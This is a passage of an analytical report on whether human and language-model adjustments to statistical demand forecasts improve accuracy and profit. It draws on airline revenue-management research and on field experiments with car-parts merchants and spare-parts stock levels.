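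Across the seven datasets, the system's mean squared error was on average 16.7% lower than that of the best competing method, and its mean absolute error was 6.5% lower. On the Rossmann data, the adjustments reduced Chronos-2's mean squared error by 29% but its mean absolute error by only 9%, which suggests that the system helped most by preventing some of the largest errors. However, Chronos-2 received only past sales in this comparison, and it can also use inputs such as promotions. Part of the gain must therefore come from information that Chronos-2 could have used without a language model.

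The same tests show why it matters that the language model starts from a good forecast. They included four systems in which a language model produced the forecast itself, without further training. On the Rossmann data, all four had more than twice the squared error of Chronos-2 and did worse than ARIMA, a standard, decades-old statistical method.

A language model can also change a forecast in the wrong direction, and it can't always tell from actual sales what it got wrong. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 100 for a rainy day with a promotion. The language model adds 40 for the promotion and subtracts 20 for the rain, giving 120, but customers buy 140. It may have underestimated the promotion, or the rain may not have mattered. If it concludes that promotions add 60, it will forecast 160 for the next dry promotion, when the right figure may be 140. Kwon and colleagues give this kind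 of case as the main difficulty with learning from forecast errors, which human planners also face.

Their system handles it by working out several alternative explanations once the actual figure is known and testing which would have produced the best adjustment. It stores that explanation only if the adjustment would have been better than making no change, because even the best explanation chosen with hindsight sometimes fails this check. The check limits what the system stores, but it cannot stop the system from making a bad adjustment, and passing it does not prove that the explanation was right.

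Language models can also make unnecessary changes. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025), three language models played a standard game in which a shopkeeper repeatedly orders stock before knowing demand. The models changed their orders in response to random swings in recent demand more than people do, and telling them the formula for the best order did not remove their biases. GPT-4 performed worst, while GPT-4o's orders were close to the best possible. All three models are now several generations old, and they were choosing orders, not adjusting forecasts, so newer systems may behave differently. But the second juice planner made the same mistake, and a company that lets a language model adjust its forecasts should keep the original numbers and check whether the model is reacting to noise.

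## What airline analysts add to the demand forecast

Airline analysts, like supply-chain planners, often adjust a forecast because they know about an event that the bookings don't yet reflect. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues, 2019) describes how analysts at airlines and railways check booking patterns by hand. When demand seems unusual, they change the recorded data, the forecast or the booking limits, relying on intuition to decide whether and how to intervene.

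A manufacturer can usually compare the system forecast and the final forecast with sales at the end of the month. This is harder for an airline because its booking limits hide part of the demand, and an analyst who changes the forecast also changes what the airline sells.

### Demand the airline never sees

Suppose an airline limits the cheap fare on a 100-seat flight to 70 bookings. The software forecasts 72 requests for that fare, and an analyst who knows about a festival raises the forecast to 90. If 95 people want the fare, the airline sells 70 tickets, closes the fare and doesn't count the other 25 people. The analyst's forecast is 5 below real demand, while the software's is 23 below. But the airline recorded only 70 bookings, so the analyst appears to be off by 20 and the software by 2.

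Airlines therefore estimate how many people they turned away, a process they call unconstraining. Banerjee and colleagues describe several methods. The most direct is to keep taking requests after the fare has reached its booking limit, but then the airline has to find seats for those people. Another method discards the closed flight's figure and uses the average from flights on which the fare stayed open. This makes the estimate too low, because the flights that closed were the busy ones.

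The booking-profile method estimates demand from the timing of bookings. If a fare closed 30 days before departure with 70 bookings, and quieter flights usually have 70% of their bookings by then, the estimate is 100 bookings.

Banerjee and his co-authors consider expectation maximization the most common and most reliable method. The software starts with the average and spread of demand on similar flights and uses them to estimate demand on a flight that reached its limit. It adds that estimate to the data, recalculates the average and spread, and repeats the process until the numbers barely change. If the cheap fare stayed open on three similar flights and sold 50, 60 and 70 tickets, and demand follows a normal distribution, the final estimate for the flight where the fare closed is about 76.

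The airline can therefore score the same two forecasts against very different "actual" figures:

| Figure used as actual demand | Demand | System forecast (72) misses by | Analyst's forecast (90) misses by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded bookings | 70 | 2 | 20 |
| Average of flights where the fare stayed open | 60 | 12 | 30 |
| Expectation maximization | 76 | 4 | 14 |
| Booking profile | 100 | 28 | 10 |
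| Real demand, which nobody knows | 95 | 23 | 5 |

The analyst was much closer to real demand than the automated forecast was, but looks worse when judged against three of the four figures the airline could use. Averages and expectation maximization both estimate the missing demand from ordinary flights, so they are least reliable on unusual flights, where an analyst with private information has most to add. The booking profile gets close here only because festival visitors happened to book at the usual pace. If they had booked early, so that 85% of them had tickets when the fare closed, real demand would have been about 82. The estimate would still be 100, which would make the analyst look more accurate than they were.

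Bookings are more likely to confirm an analyst's correct cut to a forecast than a correct increase. Rennie and colleagues point out that an unexpected fall in demand always reduces bookings, but an unexpected rise may not increase them if the fare has already reached its booking limit. If an airline found that its analysts' cuts did better than their increases, as supply-chain researchers have, part of the difference could come from demand that bookings didn't record.

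### Forecasts that shape their own bookings

Estimating the missing demand doesn't solve the other problem, which is that the analyst's change affects the bookings. Many passengers buy the cheapest fare on sale even if they would pay more. Suppose that on the same flight 20 late bookers will pay the full fare of $400. Another 80 people ask for the $150 fare early on, and half of those who can't get it pay $400 instead. As in the earlier example, the airline holds as many seats for the full fare as it forecasts full-fare passengers:

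| Full-fare forecast | Cheap seats on sale | Early bookers refused | Full-fare bookings | Forecast misses by | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | $21,000 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 25 | 5 | $20,500 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | $20,000 |

The forecast of 40 is off by ten but earns $1,000 more than the forecast of 20, which is exactly right and earns the least. This is because turning away a cheap booking gives up $150 for a 50% chance of bringing in $400, which is worth $200 on average.

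The problem gets worse if the software updates its forecast from these bookings. Suppose it starts with a forecast of 40 and sets each new forecast to the last flight's full-fare bookings. The forecast falls to 30, then to 25, and eventually to 20. At each step, full-fare bookings fall short of the forecast, so the software puts more cheap seats on sale, and even fewer passengers pay the full fare. Revenue management researchers call this the spiral-down effect.

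An analyst could stop the spiral by raising the forecast to 40 for every flight. The airline's records would show this forecast as too high by ten every time, and anyone who measured forecast value added would tell the analyst to stop. But the change would raise revenue only if enough of the refused passengers paid the higher fare. If one in four did, the airline would earn $19,000 with a forecast of 40, which is $1,000 less than with a forecast of 20. The airline can't learn this share from flights on which the cheap fare stayed open, because it refused nobody on them.

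An analyst's work on one flight also affects the forecasts for later ones. According to Rennie and colleagues, unusual demand does harm in foresight, when a wrong forecast leads to the wrong booking limits, and in hindsight, when the unusual flight stays in the data used for future forecasts. Suppose a flight normally has 30 full-fare passengers and a conference brings 60. Exponential smoothing that gives the latest flight a weight of 0.1 raises the next forecast to 33. The airline then holds three seats too many on the next flight and slightly fewer on each flight after that, for a total of 30 seats. If early bookers would have filled them at $150 each, the airline loses $4,500.

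The analyst can prevent this by removing the conference flight from the history, and Banerjee and colleagues recommend smoothing out such one-off spikes and dips. Most of the benefit comes on flights whose forecasts nobody adjusted, so anyone comparing system and final forecasts flight by flight would credit it to the software. An analyst can also remove the wrong data. If the extra passengers came because a large employer had moved to the city, deleting them would only mean that the software's forecasts took longer to reflect the higher demand.

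### What a correct adjustment is worth

Researchers can avoid both problems with a simulation, because they set the demand themselves. Rennie and colleagues simulated a departure with 200 seats and seven fares between 175 and 400. Half the customers were tourists, who tended to book early, and half were business travellers, who tended to book late and could often pay more. On a normal departure, about 240 people asked for a seat, with a standard deviation of about 15. Each customer bought the cheapest fare on offer if they could afford it.

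The software's forecast was right for normal demand. The researchers then raised or lowered demand by 12.5% or 25%. They compared the revenue from the uncorrected forecast with the revenue when the software had the right forecast from the start. They did this for two ways of setting booking limits. One was the standard rule, known as EMSRb, which extends the two-fare calculation in Belobaba's slides to many fares. The other was a version that takes into account that customers buy the cheapest fare available. The table shows how much revenue changed when the forecast was corrected, averaged over departures with forecast demand at 90%, 120% and 150% of capacity:

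| Real demand compared with the forecast | Standard rule | Rule adapted to customers who buy the cheapest fare |
|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | +7.5% | +6.9% |
| 12.5% lower | +3.6% | +4.4% |
| 12.5% higher | −2.5% | +3.3% |
| 25% higher | −4.2% | +7.4% |

A correct adjustment always raised revenue with the adapted rule, but with the standard rule, correcting a forecast that was too low reduced revenue. The standard rule tends to hold too many seats for expensive fares, so some seats go unsold. A forecast that is too low makes it hold fewer, which partly offsets this error until an analyst corrects the forecast.

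The airline earned more with a forecast that was too high in the simplified flight with 20 late bookers, and with one that was too low in the simulation with the standard rule. Which error helps depends on the fares, the customers and the software, but in both cases the error happens to compensate for a flaw in the rule that sets the limits. Rennie and her co-authors argue that an airline should not want an automated system to depend on this, which seems right. It would be better to fix the rule than to ask analysts to maintain an error that offsets the flaw.

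Cutting a forecast that was too high raised revenue under both rules. Supply-chain research also found that cuts work better than increases, but that was because planners raised forecasts too far. The analyst in this simulation always enters the right number, so the difference between cuts and increases comes entirely from the optimizer.

The gain from correcting a forecast also depends heavily on demand relative to capacity. With the standard rule, correcting a forecast that was 25% too high raised revenue by only 0.1% when forecast demand was 90% of capacity, but by 12.2% when it was 150%. As in the 100-seat example, the forecast hardly affects revenue when the booking limits turn nobody away.

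Adjustments were usually worth more when demand shifted further, whether it rose or fell. The simulated adjustments are based on the exact size of the shift, so a large one always responds to a large forecast error. Real analysts can make large adjustments when nothing has changed, so this result doesn't show that their large adjustments are better than their small ones.

### How soon an analyst can know

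Rennie and colleagues also used the simulation to test how well software can recognize unusual demand from bookings alone. Their method looks at each departure's whole booking curve to date, estimates how the rest will develop, and flags departures that lie far from the others. They scored it by averaging the share of unusual departures it flagged and the share of normal ones it did not flag. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

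The method worked well for shifts in demand of 10% or more. For shifts of 5% the score was at best about 0.75, and for shifts of 1% it was close to 0.5. On a flight with 240 expected requests, 1% is two or three people, while demand on a normal day often differs from the average by 15. An analyst who watches the bookings and changes the forecast by a percent or two is therefore almost certainly reacting to noise. The simulation doesn't show this for an analyst who changes the forecast after hearing of a small group booking, because that information doesn't come from watching the bookings.

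Timing limits the method more than the size of the demand shift does. Every method tested did poorly very early in the booking period, because too few people had booked. With the period divided into 30 intervals, scores improved quickly from about 21 intervals before departure. But early corrections are worth more because the airline still has most of its seats to sell, and the revenue gain from flagging unusual departures peaked early in the booking period. Rennie and her co-authors conclude that the airline needs prior information or an analyst's expertise at the earliest stage.

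In the simulation, airline analysts help most when they learn of a change in demand early. A conference organizer may announce the date a year ahead, when the flight has no bookings for the software to learn from. The analyst can then hold seats for delegates before early bookers take them. Once delegates start to book, the software can detect the change itself, and the analyst's information is much less useful.

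Between those two points, the analyst may still be faster than the software, which largely ignores a blip until it persists. Reuters Events' *Why statistics + storytelling = reliable revenue management*, an article for practitioners, advises revenue managers to ask other departments what is going on, even if they have no hard data to explain what happened yesterday. The delay also protects the airline from overreacting to anecdotes, so an analyst should have stronger evidence than that before overriding the software.

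The gains in the simulation are an upper limit because the researchers assumed that whenever the method flagged a departure, the analyst would enter exactly the right forecast if demand really was unusual and leave the forecast alone if it was a false alarm. No real analyst is this accurate. At the household products company, planners knew about real promotions but still raised forecasts so much that they became less accurate.

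The researchers also tested the method on real data from the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, using 1,387 booking patterns for one daily departure on one stretch of line. The method flagged 66 as unusual. Thirty of these matched public holidays or other known events, which the company could enter in a calendar, and the other 36 had no obvious explanation. The company's experts judged that most of the flagged departures would have benefited from a correction. But they gave this opinion after the trains had run, about departures already labelled as unusual, and real demand was unknown. This is weaker evidence than a trial in which analysts had to decide before departure.

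### What real analysts achieved

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at US Airways. Zeni (2003), in *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems*, separated the analysts' effect from the software's and concluded that the analysts increased revenue by up to 3%.

A 3% gain is large for an airline, at least half of the 4 to 6% that Belobaba estimates good booking limits and overbooking bring in together. But 3% was the maximum, and the average may have been much lower. The experiment also measured the effect of everything analysts did with the system, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better forecasts and how much from changing the limits directly. It took place at one airline more than two decades ago, with the software of the time.

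Rennie and colleagues describe a 2007 study in *Decision Sciences* by Mukhopadhyay, Samaddar and Colville that proposes a way to measure how well adjusted and unadjusted forecasts perform when an airline can't observe all of its demand. They say its main finding is that an airline can earn significantly more if its analysts can reliably improve the forecasts for critical flights.

The finding shows that good adjustments on critical flights are valuable, as the simulation also suggests, but it doesn't establish that analysts generally make good ones. The emphasis on critical flights is still sensible, because improving the forecast for a half-empty plane usually achieves nothing.

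Neither Rennie and her co-authors nor Banerjee and colleagues, who also discuss the study, mention any result for small and large adjustments. US Airways' 3% covers all the analysts' work, so it can't be broken down by size either. The advice in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* to avoid small adjustments therefore rests on supply-chain data, from companies that sell medicines, food and household goods. It may well apply to airlines, since small shifts in bookings are mostly noise there too, but that is an extrapolation.

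Another question is whether analysts add information that a formula lacks. *Decomposing bias in expert forecasts* (Franses, 2010) suggests a way to test this and illustrates it with airline revenue forecasts. Franses notes that airline forecasts often draw partly on statistical models but mostly on expert judgement. His method splits an expert's forecast into a part that an outsider could reproduce from data and a remainder that contains the expert's intuition, then tests which of the two causes the bias.

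For example, a manager might forecast revenue of $120 million for a route when a formula based on the manager's past forecasts and the available data predicts that the manager will forecast $112 million. The remaining $8 million is intuition. If the manager's forecasts are too high on average but the predictable part is usually about right, the intuition is the source of the bias. If the predictable part is too high, the manager has a habit that a formula could learn and correct. A biased forecast can still contain useful private information, so the airline shouldn't discard the intuition just because it is too optimistic.

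### Converting accuracy into revenue

Forecasts that are 10% more accurate, whoever produces them, can raise revenue on high-demand flights by 0.5 to 3%, according to a 1990 finding by Lee cited in Bierhuizen's (2021) master's thesis on airline forecasting.

Lee's range allows a rough check of whether the US Airways figure is plausible. If revenue rises in proportion to accuracy and all flights are in high demand, analysts would have to improve accuracy by 10% at the top of the range, and by 60% at the bottom, to add 3% to revenue through better forecasts alone. If only a third of revenue came from high-demand flights and the rest gained nothing, a 10% improvement in accuracy would raise the airline's total revenue by between 0.2% and 1%.

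In the four-company supply-chain study, adjustments at the household products maker reduced errors by about 10%, and many companies did worse. If airline analysts reduce errors by about as much, better forecasts could explain a 3% gain only on the busiest flights, and only under the most favourable estimate. That would mean either that the average gain at US Airways was well below 3%, or that much of it came from what analysts did besides adjusting forecasts.

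The old estimate also depends on the rule that sets the limits. In the simulation, a more accurate forecast could raise or lower revenue on the same flight, depending on the rule, so no single conversion rate between accuracy and revenue can be right for every airline.

### Forecasts that pass through several departments

Analysts also work in a company where other people control the fares and the aircraft. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) studied this with detailed data and internal models from a large US airline. They found that the airline's prices did not fit well with economists' usual assumption that a company sets prices as if one rational person made all the decisions.

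Hortaçsu and colleagues describe how the airline divides the work between its network planning, pricing and revenue management departments. Each department supplies part of the input to a pricing rule from the same family as the standard rule in the simulation. The researchers could explain the prices the airline actually charged once they accounted for these separate decisions.

An earlier version of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* reports more specifically that the departments coordinated badly, forecasts were persistently biased, and pricing ignored how changing one ticket's price affects demand for the airline's other tickets. The researchers estimated that correcting one team's biases would have little effect on the market if the other teams carried on as before.

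Even a very good analyst is limited when another department has adapted to the forecast's errors. Suppose revenue management's forecasts are always 10% too high, and the pricing department has chosen its fares by watching what sells at those forecasts. An analyst who removes the bias will change the booking limits, but the fares will still suit the old ones. A steady bias is the easiest error to fix in a supply chain, because a formula can do it, but at this airline fixing it would apparently not earn much unless the departments changed their practices together.

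The study doesn't show that the analysts caused the bias, since the software could have produced it too. It also doesn't show that passengers would gain if the airline worked perfectly. In a simulation where a single rational decision-maker set prices, total welfare, the combined benefit to passengers and the airline, was lower than under the airline's actual practices.

### The revenue claims and the public record

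Practitioners often put a much higher value on analysts. Bacon writes in *Man vs machine on the battlefield of airline revenue management* that a sophisticated revenue management system raises revenue by more than 5%, but only with experienced analysts who maintain the system and intervene when appropriate. He calculates that about 50 people at a large airline could be responsible for $1 billion to $2 billion a year, or $20 million to $40 million each.

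This reasoning credits the analysts with everything the system earns. They may well be necessary, since software with badly set parameters could do a lot of harm. But the software is necessary too, so the same reasoning could credit it with the full amount. An airline needs to know how much revenue it would lose if the analysts stopped adjusting the forecast and the software kept running.

The US Airways experiment comes closer to answering this, but other researchers have not described its result consistently. According to the abstract, analysts added up to 3% in incremental revenue. Rennie and colleagues write that analysts accounted for around 3% of the additional revenue generated during the study. The difference is enormous. The next table applies each version to an imaginary airline with revenue of $20 billion and 50 analysts, and assumes that "additional revenue" means the 5% that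 revenue management brings in:

| Claim | Revenue the analysts add | Per analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Bacon: the whole 5% gain | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Zeni: up to 3% of revenue | Up to $600 million | Up to $12 million |
| Rennie and colleagues: 3% of the additional revenue | $30 million | $600,000 |

The abstract is the better guide to Zeni's own conclusion. Even at the lowest figure, an analyst would probably earn back their salary several times over. But the wide range of figures is a reason not to rely much on a single experiment that other researchers cite in different ways.

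Bacon also mentions that some airlines are experimenting with machine learning that copies what experienced analysts do. This could work for the predictable part of their adjustments, and Franses and Legerstee found that a large part of managers' adjustments at the Dutch-based pharmaceutical company was predictable. But a model trained this way would learn the analysts' bad habits as well as their good ones, unless the airline could mark which interventions in the training data had made money.

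Few airlines or researchers have published evidence on what analysts add to the forecast. Banerjee and colleagues reviewed about 120 works on forecasting demand for passenger transport, and only two were about expert judgement, one on cruise lines and the other the study by Mukhopadhyay and his co-authors. In their table of studies that compared forecasting methods, no two used the same data. They asked several researchers to share datasets, but none agreed, so they published one of their own, with almost a million booking transactions from a transport company. Reviewers had already complained in 1999 that airlines were reluctant to share information.

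Airlines may not have much of this evidence themselves. Bacon writes in *How to forecast more accurately* that they don't always measure forecast accuracy in a disciplined way. If an airline doesn't keep the system forecast when an analyst changes it, it can't calculate forecast value added, even for a flight on which every fare stayed open until departure.

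## Forecast accuracy and profit in field experiments

A company can measure how adjustments affect accuracy by keeping every system forecast and scoring every adjustment, but it can't learn from this whether the adjustments raised profits. To find that out, researchers have to let people adjust the forecasts for some products and not others, then compare profits.

As on the simplified 100-seat flight, accuracy and profit can diverge because forecasting too low and forecasting too high rarely cost the same. Suppose a car-parts retailer earns $60 on each alternator it sells and loses $10 on each one left over. Demand is equally likely to be 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120. If the company stocks exactly what it forecasts, three possible forecasts give these results:

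| Forecast and stock | Average miss | Average cost of shortages and leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 units | $420 |
| 110 | 14 units | $240 |
| 120 | 20 units | $200 |

The most accurate forecast costs the most because being one alternator short costs six times as much as having one too many. The company should stock enough to cover demand about 86% of the time (60 divided by 70), which here is 120 alternators.

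The company would still do better to forecast 100 rather than 120 and let the stocking software add the other 20, because people who use the forecast for something else, such as a sales target, need an unbiased estimate. In practice, forecasters often build the cost of a shortage into the forecast. *Enriching demand forecasts with managerial information to improve inventory replenishment decisions* (Rekik, Glock and Syntetos, 2017) cites an estimate that experts treat a forecast that is too low as about 40% worse than one that is too high by the same amount. Someone with those preferences would choose a forecast that demand stays below 58% of the time, so part of the upward bias in adjusted forecasts may be deliberate.

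Profit also comes mostly from a small share of products. At a car-parts chain studied by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, the top-earning tenth of SKUs brought in 62% of the gross margin and the bottom half only 4%. If accuracy were measured with every SKU weighted equally, merchants would score better for improving the forecasts of thousands of parts that earn almost nothing, even if they made the forecasts for the best earners worse.

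### The objection to forecast value added

Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, argues that companies should not use forecast value added as a permanent management tool. He recommends instead measuring errors in money and forecasting a range of possible outcomes. This is close to what Lokad, the supply-chain optimization software company where he is head of communication, sells. His article appeared in *Foresight*, a journal for forecasting practitioners.

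Doherty's main complaint is that forecast value added treats accuracy as valuable in itself. A department could improve the forecast and still lose the company money, or make it worse at no noticeable cost. Gilliland, who popularized the measure, partly agrees and advises companies to check whether a one-point gain in accuracy justifies the salary of the analyst who produced it. Doherty replies that this check still assumes a larger gain would be worth more, which the alternator example shows is not always true.

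Doherty also objects that the measure can't show why an adjustment worked. In his example, a marketing manager raises the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, and sales rise, but they could have risen for other reasons. He concludes that companies are only recording lucky and unlucky changes. This goes too far, because a company can find out whether adjustments reduce the error on average without knowing why each one worked, and luck tends to cancel out over thousands of forecasts. The objection is stronger when a manager looks at one person's record over a few months.

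Finally, Doherty argues that companies should automate forecasting and stop collecting adjustments. He points out that the 50 best methods in the M5 competition all used machine learning, and that a student with little forecasting experience built the winning model. But the entrants forecast Walmart's sales from historical data, so the competition compared software and did not test whether staff with private information could have improved its forecasts. Doherty accepts that a single forecast value added analysis can help show overconfident planners how little their changes achieve.

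A 2025 experiment gives good support to his point about profit but contradicts his advice to automate. Kesavan and his co-authors found that better forecasts need not bring better profits, and that the software earned less when nobody could adjust its forecasts.

### Two experiments with car-parts merchants

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million different parts, while an average shop has room for about 25,000. Software predicts which parts are most likely to sell in each of thousands of shops, and a handful of managers can override the software's choices.

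Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested such overrides at a car-parts retailer. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the study was a randomized controlled trial with the corporate buyers ("merchants") responsible for stocking. The buyers could replace the software's decisions with their own, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

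Merchants reduced profitability overall, but they increased it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, and reduced it for mature and declining products. This makes sense if the software learns from past sales, because a new part has few of them and the merchant may know which cars it fits and how many are on the road. The merchant has much less to add for a part that has sold steadily for ten years.

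In the 2025 experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, merchants at a spare parts chain could change only the forecast, which the inventory software then used to calculate the stocking decision. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that profit was 4.92% higher than with the software alone.

The experiment covered 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers, managed by 24 merchants. It compared an automation group, which used the software's forecast unchanged, with an augmentation group, in which merchants could adjust it. The two groups were similar in margin, existing stock, supplier size and share of growth products. The biggest difference, in markup, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For the average SKU, the review added the part to about five shops and removed it from about 21.

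Kesavan and colleagues reran the analysis in seven other ways, for example with higher and lower costs of holding stock, without the most extreme profits, and without any profit from leftover stock. The merchants did better each time. One check dropped SKUs with no sales, reducing the sample from 454,252 observations to 45,775. Most of these parts evidently sold nothing in most of the shops.

| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
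|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The software's decision | The forecast the software used |
| Effect on profit, compared with software alone | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Growth products | Merchants raised profit | Merchants raised profit most |
| Older products | Merchants lowered profit | Merchants raised profit, but only for the better earners |

It is unclear whether the two experiments took place at the same company. Two of the researchers worked on both, and both companies sell car parts. The journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* says the 2025 chain was American. But neither abstract names the retailer, nor does the 2025 appendix. The United States has many car-parts chains, so these similarities are weak evidence that the company was the same.

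### Where the 2025 gain came from

The researchers expected merchants to improve forecasts most when they had the motive, opportunity and ability to do so. They used a SKU's margin to represent motive, its stage of life for opportunity and the size of its supplier for ability. "High-margin" SKUs here are the half that earned the most total gross margin (unit sales times margin per unit) in the previous year, so a cheap filter that sells in huge numbers can be one.

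The next table shows the mean squared error of each group's forecasts. To make the groups comparable, the researchers divided each SKU's forecast by the number of shops under review.

| Type of SKU | Number of SKUs | Error, software alone | Error, with merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-margin | 8,742 | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low-margin | 8,734 | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| Growth | 521 | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 16,955 | 2.26 | 2.25 |
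| Large supplier | 8,903 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Small supplier | 8,573 | 3.12 | 3.04 |

Only the improvements for high-margin and growth products were statistically significant. The software's error was largest for growth products, and merchants cut it by more than half. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 521 SKUs. For established products, the merchants' many adjustments left the overall error almost unchanged.

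The profit results match the accuracy results for margin and life cycle but not for supplier size. Merchants added clearly more profit on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small ones, but they improved accuracy by about the same small amount for both, and neither accuracy gain was distinguishable from chance. They may have corrected the most costly errors, such as too little stock of a part in demand, while making less costly errors elsewhere. Mean squared error counts both kinds equally. A company that judged the merchants by accuracy would have seen no reason to keep them working on large suppliers' parts.

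Kesavan and his co-authors also ranked the SKUs by the previous year's gross margin and divided them into ten equal groups. They measured the effect on profit in standard deviations, which makes the groups comparable but can't be read as dollars:

| SKUs ranked by gross margin | Share of gross margin | Effect of merchants on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 61.7% | +0.495 |
| Next 10% | 21.0% | +0.233 |
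| Next 10% | 8.5% | +0.071 |
| Next 30% | 6.2% | Between −0.003 and +0.018, not significant |
| Next 10% | 1.5% | −0.041 |
| Next 10% | 0.7% | −0.026 |
| Next 10% | 0.4% | −0.006, weakly significant |
| Bottom 10% | 0.2% | +0.004, not significant |

The top fifth of the SKUs produced 97% of the total gain. The top 30% produced 107% of it, because merchants slightly reduced profit on the rest. If merchants had adjusted only that 30%, the chain would have earned a little more and they would have had about 12,000 fewer SKUs to review. The cut-off comes from the same data as the result, so it might differ at another company. But a chain can calculate last year's gross margin before anyone starts work, which makes it a more practical guide to which SKUs to adjust than the quality of the merchant's information.

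### Frequent, moderate adjustments

The merchants' adjustments in 2025 easily met the covariance condition. They added 2,361 in variance but removed 4,130 (twice the covariance) by offsetting the software's errors, for a net reduction of about 1,768.

The same figures show whether the merchants adjusted by the right amount. If every adjustment had been multiplied by some number k, the change in variance would have been:

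change in variance = k² × 2,361 − 2k × 2,065

| Size of every adjustment | k | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.5 | −1,475 |
| An eighth smaller | 0.875 | −1,806 |
| As the merchants made them | 1 | −1,768 |
| Half as large again | 1.5 | −882 |
| Twice as large | 2 | +1,185 |

The merchants' adjustments were close to the best possible size. Shrinking every adjustment by an eighth would have reduced the variance only slightly more. Doubling them would have made the forecasts worse than the software's, even with the same information. These merchants were much better calibrated than the managers in 35 countries studied by Franses and Legerstee, who gave their own opinion too much weight. However, the calculation pools all SKUs, and the merchants' forecasts for the low-margin half may still have been worse than the software's.

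Merchants adjusted most of the forecasts they saw. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82% of high-margin SKUs, by an average of 17%, and for 79% of low-margin SKUs, by an average of 13%. Among parts from large suppliers, they changed 73% of high-margin forecasts, by an average of 14%, and 72% of low-margin forecasts, by an average of 12%.

A typical adjustment at the car-parts chain was small or borderline by the standard of the manufacturers in the four-company study. Limiting merchants to rare, large adjustments would have prevented many of the ones they made.

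Kesavan and his co-authors report averages, so a few large adjustments may have produced most of the profit. Their comparison of high-margin and low-margin products is more informative. Merchants adjusted both about as often, and the size of the adjustments differed by only a few percentage points. Among established products, profit clearly rose in the high-margin half but not in the low-margin half. Which product a merchant adjusted mattered far more than the small difference in adjustment size.

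### Why the two experiments disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain these results, since the 2020 loss was statistically significant and the 2025 gain held in seven other versions of the analysis.

The mix of products doesn't explain much either. Merchants helped with growth products in both experiments, so a larger share of these products would favour merchants, but only 3% of the SKUs in 2025 were growth products. With every SKU weighted equally, the extra gain on growth products accounts for about a fifth of the average effect in the researchers' model. Most of the gain came from established products, for which merchants did harm in 2020.

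A more promising explanation is the stage at which people stepped in. In the alternator example, the software forecasts demand of 100 and recommends stocking 120. Suppose a merchant learns that a nearby repair chain is expanding and correctly expects demand to be 20 higher. Demand is now equally likely to be 100, 110, 120, 130 or 140. If the merchant adjusts the forecast to 120, the software adds its margin of 20 and stocks 140, and shortages and leftovers cost $200 on average. But a merchant who sees only the recommended stock of 120 may decide that it already matches the demand they expect and leave it alone. The average cost is then $420, the same as with no safety margin.

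A merchant who understood the software could have raised the stock to 140 directly. Rekik and colleagues show mathematically that changing an order this way is equivalent to updating the demand forecast and recalculating the order. In practice the results differ, because a person who overrides the order has to do the software's calculation in their head, and people do this badly. Rekik and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which MBA students ordered stock for a product with uncertain demand. The students moved their orders toward recent demand and kept them too close to average demand, and professional buyers later did the same.

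Other research suggests that companies get more from people's forecasts than from their decisions. In eight experiments summarized in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Flicker (2025) turned managers' forecasts into a corrected estimate of how likely each level of demand was, and used it to calculate the order. These orders were better than both the managers' own orders and those of an algorithm alone. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, find that people's judgement can be a useful input to an algorithm even when their own forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's. They suggest asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for a complete forecast.

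The stage at which merchants intervened is the most likely explanation, but it is unproven because the two experiments also differed in other ways, possibly including the company, the merchants and the quality of the software. Even if the retailer was the same, its software and merchants could have changed between the experiments. To settle the question, a retailer would have to randomly assign similar parts to merchants who adjust the forecast, merchants who override the decision, and software alone, all at the same time.

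### Adjusting the stock level directly

Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim (2016), in *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels*, studied direct changes to stock decisions at the European logistics arm of an international electronics manufacturer, which supplied spare parts for equipment such as printers. Each month the company's software set an order-up-to level for every part, the amount to which new orders should restore the stock. Four people in the logistics department could change this level. Between April 2009 and May 2011, they made 4,419 changes to the levels of about 1,800 parts.

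The researchers simulated what would have happened without the changes, using the 407 parts that had enough consecutive orders. They did this with two versions of the ordering rule. The fill rate in the table is the share of demand the company could meet from stock:

| Parts and ordering rule | Change in money tied up in stock | Fill rate without adjustments | Fill rate with adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
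| More important parts, rule based on current stock | −0.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| More important parts, rule based on recent demand | −3.2% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| Less important parts, rule based on current stock | +1.0% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Less important parts, rule based on recent demand | +0.1% | 89.1% | 89.3% |

Syntetos and colleagues conclude that the managers offered a small advantage, which seems slightly generous. Only the top row shows an improvement without a trade-off, and it is 0.6%. In the other rows, the company either saved money and served customers less well, or spent more and served them slightly better. The researchers had no data on the cost of shortages, so they couldn't tell whether those trade-offs were worthwhile. They also note that the benefit was smaller than researchers usually find when people adjust forecasts, which fits the difference between the two car-parts experiments.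 As with forecasts, lowering stock levels helped more than raising them.

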